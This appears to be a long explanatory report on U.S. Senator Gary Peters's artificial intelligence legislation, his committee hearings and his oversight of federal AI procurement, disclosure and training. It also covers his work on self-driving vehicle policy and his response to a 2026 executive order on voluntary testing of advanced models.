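# Senator Gary Peters on Artificial Intelligence: His Laws, Hearings and Oversight of Federal Use

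## Who is Gary Peters, and what can he do about AI?

Gary Peters (born 1958), a Democrat, is the senior United States senator from Michigan and has held his seat since January 2015. His work on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns the federal government's own use of it, specifically how agencies buy AI systems and what they disclose about them. He did much of this work as chair of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC), which oversees the organisation and conduct of federal agencies. He was the committee's ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party, from January 2019 until he became chair on 3 February 2021. He chaired the committee until 3 January 2025 and became ranking member again when Republicans took over the Senate that month.

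Peters entered the Senate after three terms in the House of Representatives. Earlier he had worked for 22 years as an investment adviser and served as an officer in the Navy Reserve. On 28 January 2025 he announced that he would not seek re-election. Abdul El-Sayed, also a Democrat, won the seat in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026). Peters's term and the current Congress both end on 3 January 2027. Any of his bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and another senator would have to reintroduce them.

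### What the committee controls

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC) handles much of the legislation on the Department of Homeland Security. Under the Senate's standing rules, it also handles the structure of the executive branch, the civil service and government information. In practice, this gives it a large say over federal procurement (how agencies choose, contract for and buy goods and services), the hiring and training of federal employees, and the security of civilian agencies' computer networks. It has three subcommittees, including one for investigations and one that covers the federal workforce.

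HSGAC has little jurisdiction over AI companies that never sell to the government. The Senate Commerce Committee handles consumer protection and oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright. A bill to license AI developers in general, or to make them test models before release, would normally go to one of those two committees, and chairing HSGAC would not have been enough for Peters to move it through his own.

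The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC) can set the terms on which the government buys AI. Brendan Bordelon of Politico profiled Peters in July 2023, and HSGAC's *Politico Profiles Peters’ Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the main passages. Bordelon found that Peters's bills dealt only with the federal government. Daniel Ho, a Stanford scholar who sat on the White House's AI advisory committee, told Bordelon that the government would be one of the largest buyers of AI systems, so its standards would affect the wider market. Peters made a related argument that federal rules let Congress test ideas in practice, and those that work could become a model for the commercial sector. This is a forecast of how vendors and later Congresses will behave. A vendor can also sell agencies one version of a product and everyone else another, and a procurement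 rule doesn't prevent this.

### What changed when he lost the chair

A committee chair decides which hearings to hold, invites most of the witnesses and chooses which bills come up for a committee vote. Peters used these powers to hold a series of AI hearings in 2023 and, by July of that year, to send two AI bills to the Senate floor. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, succeeded him as chair in January 2025. Peters can still introduce any bill, but he cannot make the committee vote on it.

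The power to compel documents also shifted, because only the chair can start issuing a subpoena, a legally binding demand for testimony or records. HSGAC's rules have long let the ranking member object, but an objection only sends the matter to a committee vote, where the majority party has more seats. The minority has a weaker tool, a 1928 statute that requires agencies to hand over information when any five HSGAC members ask for it. The committee's Democrats can make such a request without Republican help, but the courts have not settled whether members can enforce it if an agency ignores it.

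Peters kept other powers when he lost the chair. As ranking member, he can write to agencies, publish minority staff reports and receive whistleblower disclosures. He can also request audits from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO gives requests from ranking members the same standing as requests from chairs. He can still legislate if he finds Republican partners. Capitol Releases' *Gary C. Peters* lists a press release from 1 October 2026 on the Senate's passage of a bill by Peters and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, to protect commercial satellites from cyberattack.

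### How a federal AI rule takes effect

A senator introduces a bill, and the Senate refers it to a committee. If the chair schedules it and a majority of the committee approves it, the bill goes to the full Senate. There it can pass on its own, which for a minor bill usually means that no senator objects, or as part of a larger bill that Congress has to pass. Congress often attaches unrelated bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defence law. The House must approve the same text before the president can sign it.

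Bordelon thought the two bills that Peters had on the floor in 2023 were more likely to pass in a larger package than on their own, and the earlier record supports him. Bordelon's profile lists five AI measures associated with Peters that had already become law. Two, on deepfakes (forged video or audio made with AI) and on agencies' use of AI (the Advancing American AI Act), passed in annual defence bills. A scholarship programme for future government AI specialists passed in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law mainly about semiconductors, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 passed in a year-end spending law. Only the act on AI training for federal procurement staff became law on its own. Joining a larger package makes it easier for small bills to pass, but the leaders who negotiate the package can drop or trim them late in the year without a public vote on them.

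After the president signs a bill, further steps are needed to change what agencies do. Statutes of this kind usually require the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue a memorandum, an instruction to federal agencies, by a certain date. The memorandum turns a few lines of law into tasks, such as appointing a responsible official or checking a system for bias before use. Each agency then writes its own plan, changes its contracts and trains its staff. Some years later, GAO may check whether agencies have done what the law required. It publishes findings and recommendations but cannot order an agency to follow them.

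Delays and policy changes can happen at any of these steps. A new administration can replace an OMB memorandum without Congress's approval, as long as the replacement complies with the statute. A new president can therefore change more of the rules when Congress leaves more of the details to OMB.

### The rules before his chairmanship

Peters's later laws built on two measures from December 2020. One was Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, which President Donald Trump signed on 3 December. It set out nine principles for agencies, including that their use of AI be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. It also told each agency to draw up an AI use case inventory (a list of the ways it uses or plans to use AI), update it every year and publish it, with some exemptions. Agencies had to plan either to make existing systems comply with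 the principles or to retire them.

The order had wide gaps. It excluded AI in defence and national security systems, as well as AI embedded in ordinary commercial products such as word processors. Like most executive orders, it gave citizens no right to enforce it in court, and any later president could revoke it. Two years later, Congress put the inventory requirement into law through the Advancing American AI Act, so a president could no longer revoke that part by order.

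The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020. Bordelon's profile calls it Peters's act, which slightly overstates his role. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill, and Peters was then the ranking member of the committee that considered it. The act gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should acquire and use AI. The memorandum had to suggest ways of removing barriers to the technology while protecting privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, and set out good practice for finding and reducing discriminatory bias. Within 180 days of the memorandum, each agency had to publish a plan for following it or state in writing that it did not use AI and did not expect to. The act also created a centre of AI expertise at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing and property agency, and required the federal personnel office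 to identify the skills that AI work requires.

When Peters became chair in February 2021, agencies had principles to follow and a duty to list the AI they used. The law also required OMB to issue guidance, but it had not yet done so. Neither those requirements nor the law gave people a way to appeal a decision that an automated system had helped make. The 270-day deadline for the guidance passed in September 2021, and OMB issued its memorandum in March 2024, two and a half years late. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

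### Self-driving vehicles and the Commerce Committee

Peters can also shape AI policy through the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where he is a member of the full committee and the ranking member of its surface transportation subcommittee. There he can work on rules for private companies, and he has concentrated on the auto industry, which matters most to Michigan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune and Peters Announce Joint Effort on Self-Driving Vehicles* records some of his early steps. He co-founded a bipartisan Senate caucus on transport technology and introduced a measure, later part of the 2015 highway bill, that let states spend federal money on equipment for communication between vehicles and roads.

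His main attempt at a national law was the AV START Act, which he introduced on 28 September 2017 with John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who then chaired the committee. The two senators presented it as a way to save lives and keep the United States at the forefront of self-driving technology (Office of Senator Gary Peters, *Peters, Thune Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Development of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The bill applied to passenger vehicles at levels 3, 4 and 5 of the engineers' scale for driving automation (National Law Review, 2017). At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when asked. At level 4, it needs no such help within a defined area or set of conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

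The bipartisan bill would have let the Department of Transportation exempt some vehicles from existing safety standards, which assume a human driver, so that companies could test them on public roads. It would also have barred states from regulating automated vehicles in the subject areas of the safety reports it described, according to the summary on ProPublica. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote within a week. The committee's *Senate Commerce Approves AV START Act, Other bills and nominations* quotes Thune, its chairman and Peters's partner on the bill, urging the Senate not to delay. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 28 November 2017, but the full Senate never voted on it. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Transportation Technologies Touted by Senators* attributes this to pushback from other lawmakers.

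He kept asking for a federal framework, including in a 2022 letter to the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg. On 4 February 2026 he raised it again at a full Senate Commerce Committee hearing, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). This time he tied it to the surface transportation reauthorisation, a bill that renews federal road and transit programmes every few years. According to his office's *Peters Calls for Commerce Committee to Take Bipartisan Action on Autonomous Vehicles*, he told the committee that "it's up to Congress to do something" and pointed to China's heavy investment, Michigan's car jobs and the more than 100 people who die on American roads each day.

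*Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, adds that Peters worried about a regulatory gap around level 3 vehicles and pressed Tesla and Waymo, the two companies that testified, on American manufacturing and labour. It also reports that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, agreed with Peters that the framework should go in the transportation bill. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, favoured a strong federal approach but thought this was the wrong bill for it. She noted that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which would have to apply any new rules, had lost a quarter of its staff in a year. It would be hard to fix that with a statute alone, but Peters has some influence over NHTSA's budget through his seat on the Appropriations Committee, and his office credits him with securing $13.9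 million for its automation safety office.

On 22 May 2026, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion transportation bill that included a framework for self-driving commercial vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). At a hearing of Peters's subcommittee on 9 June, Cruz said he now meant to cover trucks as well as cars, and Peters supported consistent national standards for them, according to *The Need for Speed* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2026). Peters added that the technology should support transport workers, not replace them (Office of Senator Gary Peters, *At Senate Hearing, Peters Pushes for Harnessing Emerging Technology*). The Teamsters witness doubted that companies would hold back for long from using labour-saving machines.

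At that point Cruz had not yet released a Senate bill, according to Roll Call's *Transportation safety technology drawing interest in Congress* (2026). By September Congress had settled for extending the existing programmes to 11 December 2026, according to the American Public Transportation Association's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). That date is about three weeks before Peters leaves office.

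### Questioning the White House's AI plan

The Commerce Committee also gives Peters a place to question officials whom he can no longer summon to HSGAC. On 10 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified to a Commerce subcommittee about the administration's AI Action Plan. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Peters began with a warning HSGAC had received that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had put the data of more than 300 million Americans at risk. He said that the Social Security Administration's chief data officer had been forced out after giving the warning. Peters asked why the public should trust the plan after that. Kratsios replied that he did not know the case but that the administration took data protection seriously.

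The plan also proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. Peters then asked who would decide which laws were burdensome and which were prudent. Kratsios said the heads of the agencies that fund each programme would decide. When Peters asked for a commitment that Michigan would not lose money over its laws against AI-enabled sexual exploitation and political deepfakes, Kratsios said he had no control over agencies' budgets.

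This defence of state law is compatible with support for the AV START Act, although that bill would have overridden state rules. The bill offered a federal framework to replace them, whereas the plan threatened a state's funding without specifying what federal protection would replace its laws.

His last questions were about Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Peters cited reports that agencies including the Pentagon had bought and deployed Grok although it had produced racist and antisemitic content, and he asked why the administration had ignored its own procurement standards. Kratsios answered that a presidential order required the government to buy AI that was truth-seeking and accurate. Later in the hearing he told another senator that the guidance for applying the order was not yet final, which weakens Peters's charge to the extent that it relied on that order. OMB had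 issued general guidance on buying AI in April, but it applied only to contracts that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025, after the hearing. Under questioning from Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, Kratsios agreed that antisemitic output of the kind she described was neither truth-seeking nor accurate.

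## Which AI risks does Peters stress, and what did his hearings add?

Peters held the first of his AI hearings on 8 March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he began with the opacity of AI systems, saying that often not even the engineers who design a model fully understand how it reaches its results. He then said that some models risk discriminating by race, sex, age or disability, and that a person who is denied a home loan or a college place as a result may not know that AI played any part.

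Peters also worried about risks further outside government. People could use ChatGPT and deepfakes to spread convincing falsehoods and, in the worst case, panic. If the United States fell behind China, Americans might have to buy AI from an adversary that does not share their values. AI tools might also replace workers, and Peters wanted the country to focus on tools that assist them. HSGAC could do the most about opacity and bias in the government's own systems.

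Peters had no general plan for regulating AI companies at this stage. Two months later he told Fox News that he would be "hesitant with regulation until we have a full picture", as Elkind reported in *Senate committee plans series of hearings on AI threats, opportunities* (2023). He wanted to hear from business, government, ethicists and civil rights lawyers first, and did not want to impede innovation.

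### The evidence in March 2023

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, described a case from Peters's own state. Errors in the design of the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) led it to wrongly classify up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent. People who were already close to ruin had their wages garnished and their bank accounts levied, and some went bankrupt. After years of litigation, Michigan paid the victims millions of dollars.

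Givens drew several lessons from cases like this. A faulty system repeats its error across a whole programme, so it can harm many more people than one bad official. The agency has also bought something that does not work and may have to pay for the damage. The people affected often do not know that a program is assessing them. Testing has to continue after a system goes into use, which is hard to arrange when one company designs a tool and many others deploy it. She also described an automated video interview that scored a reporter as a 73 per cent match for the job even though the reporter had answered in German.

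Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained where such errors come from. A machine learning system works out its own procedure from past data, so its designers may not know how it works or when it is failing. When Peters asked how bias gets in and whether larger datasets would fix it, Venkatasubramanian described a hiring system that a company had trained on its own past decisions. The company had favoured men, so the system learned to reject applicants whose CVs hinted that they were women, for instance by naming Smith College. He said more data with the same bias would make this worse. Developers have to examine the data, the training method and the results in use, and even then some bias may remain.

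Peters also asked what an accountable AI system would look like inside a federal agency. Venkatasubramanian said the agency would consult the people affected before buying the system and limit it to one specified task. It would see test results before signing the contract, give the vendor access to people's data only under tight control, and have its own experts supervise the system afterwards. He suggested that OMB and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House body created by Congress, should hold agencies to these practices.

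Jason Matheny, president of the research institute RAND, focused on deliberate attacks. He said language models that write software could give many more people the offensive cyber capabilities that only states then had. They could also help defenders, and he did not know which side would gain more. He also warned that AI could help design pathogens much more destructive than those found in nature. He said governments would struggle to spot such efforts because companies outside the national security system were driving the technology and harmful uses could look like harmless ones.

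Matheny made eight proposals. One was to treat the high-performance computing hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure, and to consider requiring owners to track where it goes and what it is used for. Another was to write security, safety and privacy requirements into federal purchases. He later added that outside auditors could check compliance, and that suppliers would find it simplest to bring all their products up to the government's standard. This supports Peters's hope that procurement rules will spread to the private market, although Matheny conceded that the government would not be AI's main buyer.

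### The dispute over Jordan Peterson

The March hearing began with an argument about a missing witness. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican standing in for Rand Paul as ranking member, had asked Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and author, to testify by video. Johnson said he had taken on the role only late the previous Thursday, had quickly found a qualified witness, and had told the chair's staff that Peterson would appear remotely, which the committee had the technology for. Over the weekend, he said, the majority had raised other objections, including something about a book. He called these a pretext for an ideological decision and denied that the majority had any right to vet the minority's witnesses.

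Peters replied that his staff had started planning a month earlier, had repeatedly asked the Republicans for a name and had then set a Thursday deadline. The Republicans submitted Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on Friday, two business days before the hearing. Witnesses had appeared in person for well over a year, and staff from both parties interviewed each of them beforehand. Peters said Peterson could have come on those terms and would be welcome at a later hearing.

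Peters and Johnson largely agreed on the timing but disagreed about the motive, which cannot be determined from the transcript. Johnson announced that no Republicans would attend. The transcript lists Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, as present, but Johnson was the only Republican who spoke. Peters let Johnson enter Peterson's written testimony into the record, and its call for severe legal penalties for deepfakes of living people matched Peters's own concerns. Johnson accepted an offer for Peterson to appear later, but Peterson was not among the witnesses in September or November.

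### AI in the hands of agencies

The second hearing, on 16 May 2023, moved from AI in general to the government's use of it. Sawlani, writing for a software industry association, noted that it drew less attention because Sam Altman of OpenAI was testifying to the Judiciary Committee the same day. Peters gave two examples in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2023). An algorithm that the federal tax agency used to choose people for audit was more likely to wrongly pick Black taxpayers than white ones, and the agency lacked the data and training to notice. At least a dozen states had used algorithms to decide who was eligible for disability benefits, and thousands of people lost help that let them live independently, with little chance to find out why or to appeal.

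These cases resemble MiDAS, and none depended on an especially powerful model. In each, an agency let an automated system make an important decision and had no reliable way to catch its mistakes. Peters proposed to discuss inventories of agencies' AI, ongoing audits and standards for new purchases. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023) lists Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho foundation and Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, among the witnesses. Witnesses urged Congress to require more transparency as agencies adopted the technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Witnesses Call For AI Transparency* (2023).

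Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, raised a more immediate problem. The National AI Initiative Office, one of the two bodies that Venkatasubramanian had wanted to supervise agencies' AI, had been without a director since its first, Lynne Parker, left in August 2022. Parker told Hassan that the office needed one, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government’s role* (2023).

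### How agencies buy it

At a hearing on procurement on 14 September 2023, Peters said that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, according to the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024). Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University told him that agencies often looked for products before they had defined the problem or asked whether AI was the right tool for it. Developers make hundreds of choices that determine how a system behaves. If the contract does not state the agency's goals, the vendor chooses them. Ghani wanted common contract templates, which did not exist, and purchases tied to particular uses.

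Peters asked Devaki Raj, who had co-founded the computer vision company CrowdAI, how agencies could avoid paying for hype. She advised them to prepare their own test data before inviting bids, so they could compare products on the real task. CrowdAI's own models showed why this mattered. One, built to find remote airstrips used by drug traffickers in South America, found every airstrip but also flagged so many dirt roads that intelligence analysts could not use it properly. Another mapped wildfires well in the forests of northern California but needed retraining when the fires shifted to urban areas in the south. An agency that pays for one delivery and no retraining would be left with a tool that gets worse.

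When Peters asked how to manage risk at each stage, William Roberts, who had run acquisitions at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said his team brought testers, ethics specialists and users into the planning instead of waiting until the end. The team could then consider responsible use when choosing the winning bidder and when measuring its performance afterwards. Roberts praised the AI training law that Peters had written for procurement staff but thought it covered only one of three necessary skills. He said officials also needed to understand the AI market and to negotiate contract terms, such as those on intellectual property.

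Paul, the ranking member, worried instead that federal agencies, which he said were already pressing social media companies to remove lawful speech, would use AI to do it more efficiently. His witness, the journalist Michael Shellenberger, wanted much stricter oversight of government-funded tools for moderating content. Paul relied on a recent appeals court ruling that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Paul's broader fear was that officials with bad aims would use systems that work well, whereas contract rules protect the public from faulty systems. He did not oppose contract rules and transparency, but he doubted they would help when defence agencies would not even give him unclassified documents.

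James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked the panel for a concise definition of "responsible use." After a long pause, Raj suggested equal protection and equal benefit for all Americans, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University said the answer had to vary by use, as it does for drugs and financial products. The witnesses agreed more readily on disclosure. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether they would support a law requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI or when AI helps decide something about them. All five backed the idea, including Shellenberger, and Ghani added that people also need a way to challenge the decision.

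### Philosophy, history and jobs

At a hearing on 8 November 2023, Peters looked beyond agencies and contracts. He compared AI to the industrial revolution, which brought mass production along with child labour and unsafe factories, and asked what institutions AI would need. Kelly Adkins's report and transcript, *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records that he asked three academics whether "unfettered technological innovation" would solve every problem, and all three rejected the idea.

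Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the fullest answer on jobs, a subject Peters had raised in March. He attributed more than half of the rise in American inequality to automation. He argued that earlier waves of automation had also created new tasks for workers, and that AI could do the same, for example by helping an electrician diagnose a rare fault. But he said companies were aiming to build machines that replace people. Johnson thought graduates were most at risk, but Acemoglu expected displaced office workers to compete for lower-paid jobs and push the burden onto people with less education. He acknowledged that many economists expected otherwise.

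Peters asked each witness to name one thing the government should do. Acemoglu proposed a federal agency to fund AI that helps workers and citizens. Margaret Hu of William & Mary Law School proposed amending the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to cover discrimination by automated systems. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wanted penalties for companies that innovate carelessly and lower liability for those that invest in safety. Johnson doubted that Congress could control AI. Vallor pointed to aviation, where regulation had made flying safer than driving, but Johnson thought a technology that learns after its release was different. Most of these ideas were outside HSGAC's jurisdiction, so the hearing did more to widen the discussion than to prepare a bill.

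The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI and public services on 10 January 2024. The committee's *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024) lists as witnesses Jennifer Pahlka, a former federal deputy chief technology officer; Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief innovation officer; and Beth Blauer of Johns Hopkins University. Peters told Nextgov/FCW, in *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress* (2024), that procurement was "a very effective way for us to think about AI regulation".

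Pahlka's testimony complicates that approach. She said the main federal procurement rulebook already ran to 2,400 pages, and that having so many provisions leaves officials fighting over what they mean. She urged Congress, whenever it gave agencies new duties, to ask them which obstacles it could remove. Noveck added that simpler rules would help smaller companies sell to the government. Safeguards of the kind Venkatasubramanian described would add to what buyers must check, and an agency short of skilled staff might respond by buying less AI or by treating the checks as paperwork. Blauer, by contrast, warned that agencies that adopt AI before they can manage their data will make poor and unequal decisions.

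### How far he treats AI as a catastrophic risk

At the end of the March 2023 hearing, Peters asked the witnesses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. He said people told "apocalyptic, scary stories" about it, and he asked what the risks were and how likely AGI was in the near future. Givens declined to predict and said the government first had to deal with the harms AI was already causing. Venkatasubramanian said AGI did not keep him up at night. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in an ordinary system, and he expected more powerful systems to cause the same harms on a larger scale. Matheny said he did not know when AGI would arrive, but he recommended outside tests or audits and control over where large amounts of computing power go, whatever the timing.

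Matheny's evidence counts against the view that the harms will stay the same. A system that helps someone build a pathogen poses a different problem from one that misjudges a benefit claim, and a check for bias would not reveal that danger. Peters seemed to recognize the difference. He asked Matheny how worried people should be about AI that finds biotoxins or chemical weapons, and closed the hearing by saying that AI could create entirely new cyber and biological threats. He also said the technology was moving so fast that Congress might not be able to wait for harm before regulating, as it had in the past. This is hard to reconcile with the patience he recommended to Fox News in May.

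Peters has said little in public about human extinction or people losing control of AI. When Johnson raised the possibility of AI "destroying humanity" in November 2023, Peters did not pursue it. In his opening statement that day, he mentioned risks to "human agency", but in the context of culture, values and civil liberties.

His legislative record goes somewhat further. In June 2022 Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican and then HSGAC's ranking member, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* with Peters as a co-sponsor. The government had never comprehensively assessed such risks, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022). When the committee approved the bill, its press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, listed "AI systems gone awry" among the things the country was unprepared for. Portman mentioned AI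 in his quoted statement, while Peters spoke only of unlikely, destructive threats that are hard to foresee.

Congress passed a revised version in December 2022 as part of the annual defence law. The original bill would have set up an interagency committee, but the enacted text, now in the U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*, has the secretary of homeland security and the head of the federal emergency agency coordinate the work with other departments. They must assess risks that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide, first within a year and then every ten years. The law lists threats ranging from nuclear war to supervolcanoes, but covers AI only through a general phrase about accidental or intentional threats from emerging technologies. RAND's resulting 2024 assessment included AI as one of six hazards. The law requires the government to study and plan for catastrophe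 but places no duty on the companies that develop AI.

### His response to the June 2026 order

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, after calling off a nearly identical one in May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order sets up voluntary government testing of companies' most powerful models before release, and it bars using this scheme to create a compulsory licence. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* attributes the change of course partly to the AI company Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software security flaws. Three years earlier, Matheny had warned HSGAC about models with such abilities.

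Companies may submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release, but reports differ on which release counts. NHPR says public release, while Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says release to "trusted partners", the selected organisations that get early access. Under Roll Call's reading, the government would see a model before those partners do. The order also requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian agencies' networks, to help define which models the scheme covers and to issue binding directives on defending federal systems.

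The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Statement on President Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* almost certainly refers to this order. The statement is undated and does not name the order, but Peters wrote it as ranking member and its subject fits. He said that powerful models already posed real risks to national security and that the federal government was "behind the curve". He accused the administration of gutting cybersecurity and technology offices and dismissing thousands of experts, leaving it unable to carry out its own order. He did not break down these losses, but the criticism matters because the order depends on such staff to test models and protect networks.

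Peters's emphasis had changed since 2023, when he began with opaque and biased systems and his main national security worries were adversaries' misuse of AI and Chinese leadership in it. He now began with the power of the models themselves and did not mention bias or civil rights. He was still concerned about expertise in government and still wanted to give workers a voice. He called on Congress and the administration to assure the public that AI systems are safe, but he did not say whether testing should be mandatory. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican on HSGAC, told Roll Call that it should be, and he already had a bill with Blumenthal to require it.

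## What do his AI laws require, and have agencies complied?

By the end of 2022, Peters had turned some of his concerns about the government's own use of AI into law. The AI Training Act covers the officials who buy and manage AI. The Advancing American AI Act covers contracts, disclosure and a few pilot projects. Both laws assign most of the work to OMB, and neither sets a penalty for missing a deadline.

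### Training the people who buy AI

President Joe Biden signed the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, on 17 October 2022. It gave OMB a year to provide a training programme and requires one at least annually after that. The programme is for staff who manage programmes, develop or test systems, handle contracts, run logistics or estimate costs, and agency heads can add others. The Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration are exempt.

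The course must cover how AI works, the basic features of AI systems, their benefits for government, their risks (including discrimination and loss of privacy), ways to reduce those risks, and future trends. OMB must update it at least every two years, measure how many of the intended staff take part and collect their feedback. These duties end on 17 October 2032. Peters wanted the training to protect people's "rights and liberties" from improper use of AI, according to his *Peters Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. OMB must offer the training, but the act doesn't require anyone to attend.

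The General Services Administration (GSA) ran a first training series with Stanford University in 2023, and the federal technology chiefs' page *AI Training* links that series to the act's requirements. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered for the 21 sessions in autumn 2024. Earlier that autumn, when registrations had just passed 12,000, GSA said they were up 41 per cent on the previous year, which implies about 8,500 in 2023.

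This is the latest government-wide figure available, but it is a poor measure of compliance because it counts people who registered, some of whom may not have attended. GSA also aimed the series at government employees of all kinds, so the total mixes contracting officers with staff who never buy anything. Training has continued under President Trump, with GSA starting a nine-week course on AI agents in July 2026. A House bill would widen the training and move responsibility for it from OMB to GSA, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*.

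### The Advancing American AI Act

Congress passed the second law, the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, in December 2022 as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2023. The deadlines below follow from its text.

| Duty | Responsible | First deadline | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on buying and using AI at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | DHS secretary | June 2023 | None |
| Safeguards in AI contracts | OMB | December 2023, then updates at least every two years | December 2027 |
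| AI use case inventories | OMB and each agency | February 2023 | February 2028 |
| Four pilot projects | OMB and selected agencies | Start by December 2023, full capability by December 2025 | December 2027 |

The requirement for AI contracts is closest to what Peters's witnesses later asked for. OMB must find a way to ensure that these contracts protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and settle who owns the data and how to secure it. Contracts must also address the risk that someone tampers with the training data or the algorithm. OMB had to brief HSGAC and two House committees every quarter until it had done so, and must now brief them every year. The DHS policy must give "full consideration" to the same rights and to security against misuse.

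Each agency's inventory must include planned as well as current uses of AI. Agencies must share their inventories with each other and publish them, but can withhold sensitive information, for example on law enforcement or national security. The act does not require the Department of Defense to keep an inventory and exempts intelligence agencies entirely, and these exemptions cover some of the government's most consequential uses of AI.

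The law was also meant to speed up adoption, as its pilots show. OMB had to choose four new uses of AI that link data from separate systems, including at least one in supply chains or logistics and one in areas such as fraud detection. Agencies had to plan for the risk that a system would perform badly or learn from unsuitable data. The law also raised the purchase limit under an existing scheme for innovative commercial products from $10 million to $25 million. There is little public evidence on how the pilots went. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) lists the December 2025 deadline without assessing progress, and OMB reports on the pilots to Congress in briefings that it does not have to publish.

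### Two sets of OMB memoranda

Under Biden, OMB issued two memoranda to implement these duties. M-24-10 (March 2024) governed how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 (September 2024) governed how they buy it. M-24-18 came out about nine months after the act's deadline for contract safeguards.

M-24-10 required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. Agencies also had to take minimum precautions with "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, such as testing it and assessing its effects before use. For AI that affected rights, they had to look for discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision and, where practicable, let people opt out and deal with a human instead. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could struggle to decide at what stage of a purchase to do the assessments.

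On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both memoranda. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI, according to the White House (2025). M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10. It kept the Chief AI Officers, the agency governance boards, the annual inventories and the system of waivers, but merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact" AI. This category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services.

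M-25-21 also kept most of the precautions. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep humans responsible for it. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the Chief AI Officer has waived a requirement. People must be able to get a human review and appeal "when appropriate". But the memo dropped the general duty to notify people harmed by a decision and, except for some pilots, the opt-out. It also replaced the separate checks for discrimination with a shorter reference in the impact assessment. A right of appeal is of little use to people who do not know that AI played a part, a problem Peters had warned of in 2023.

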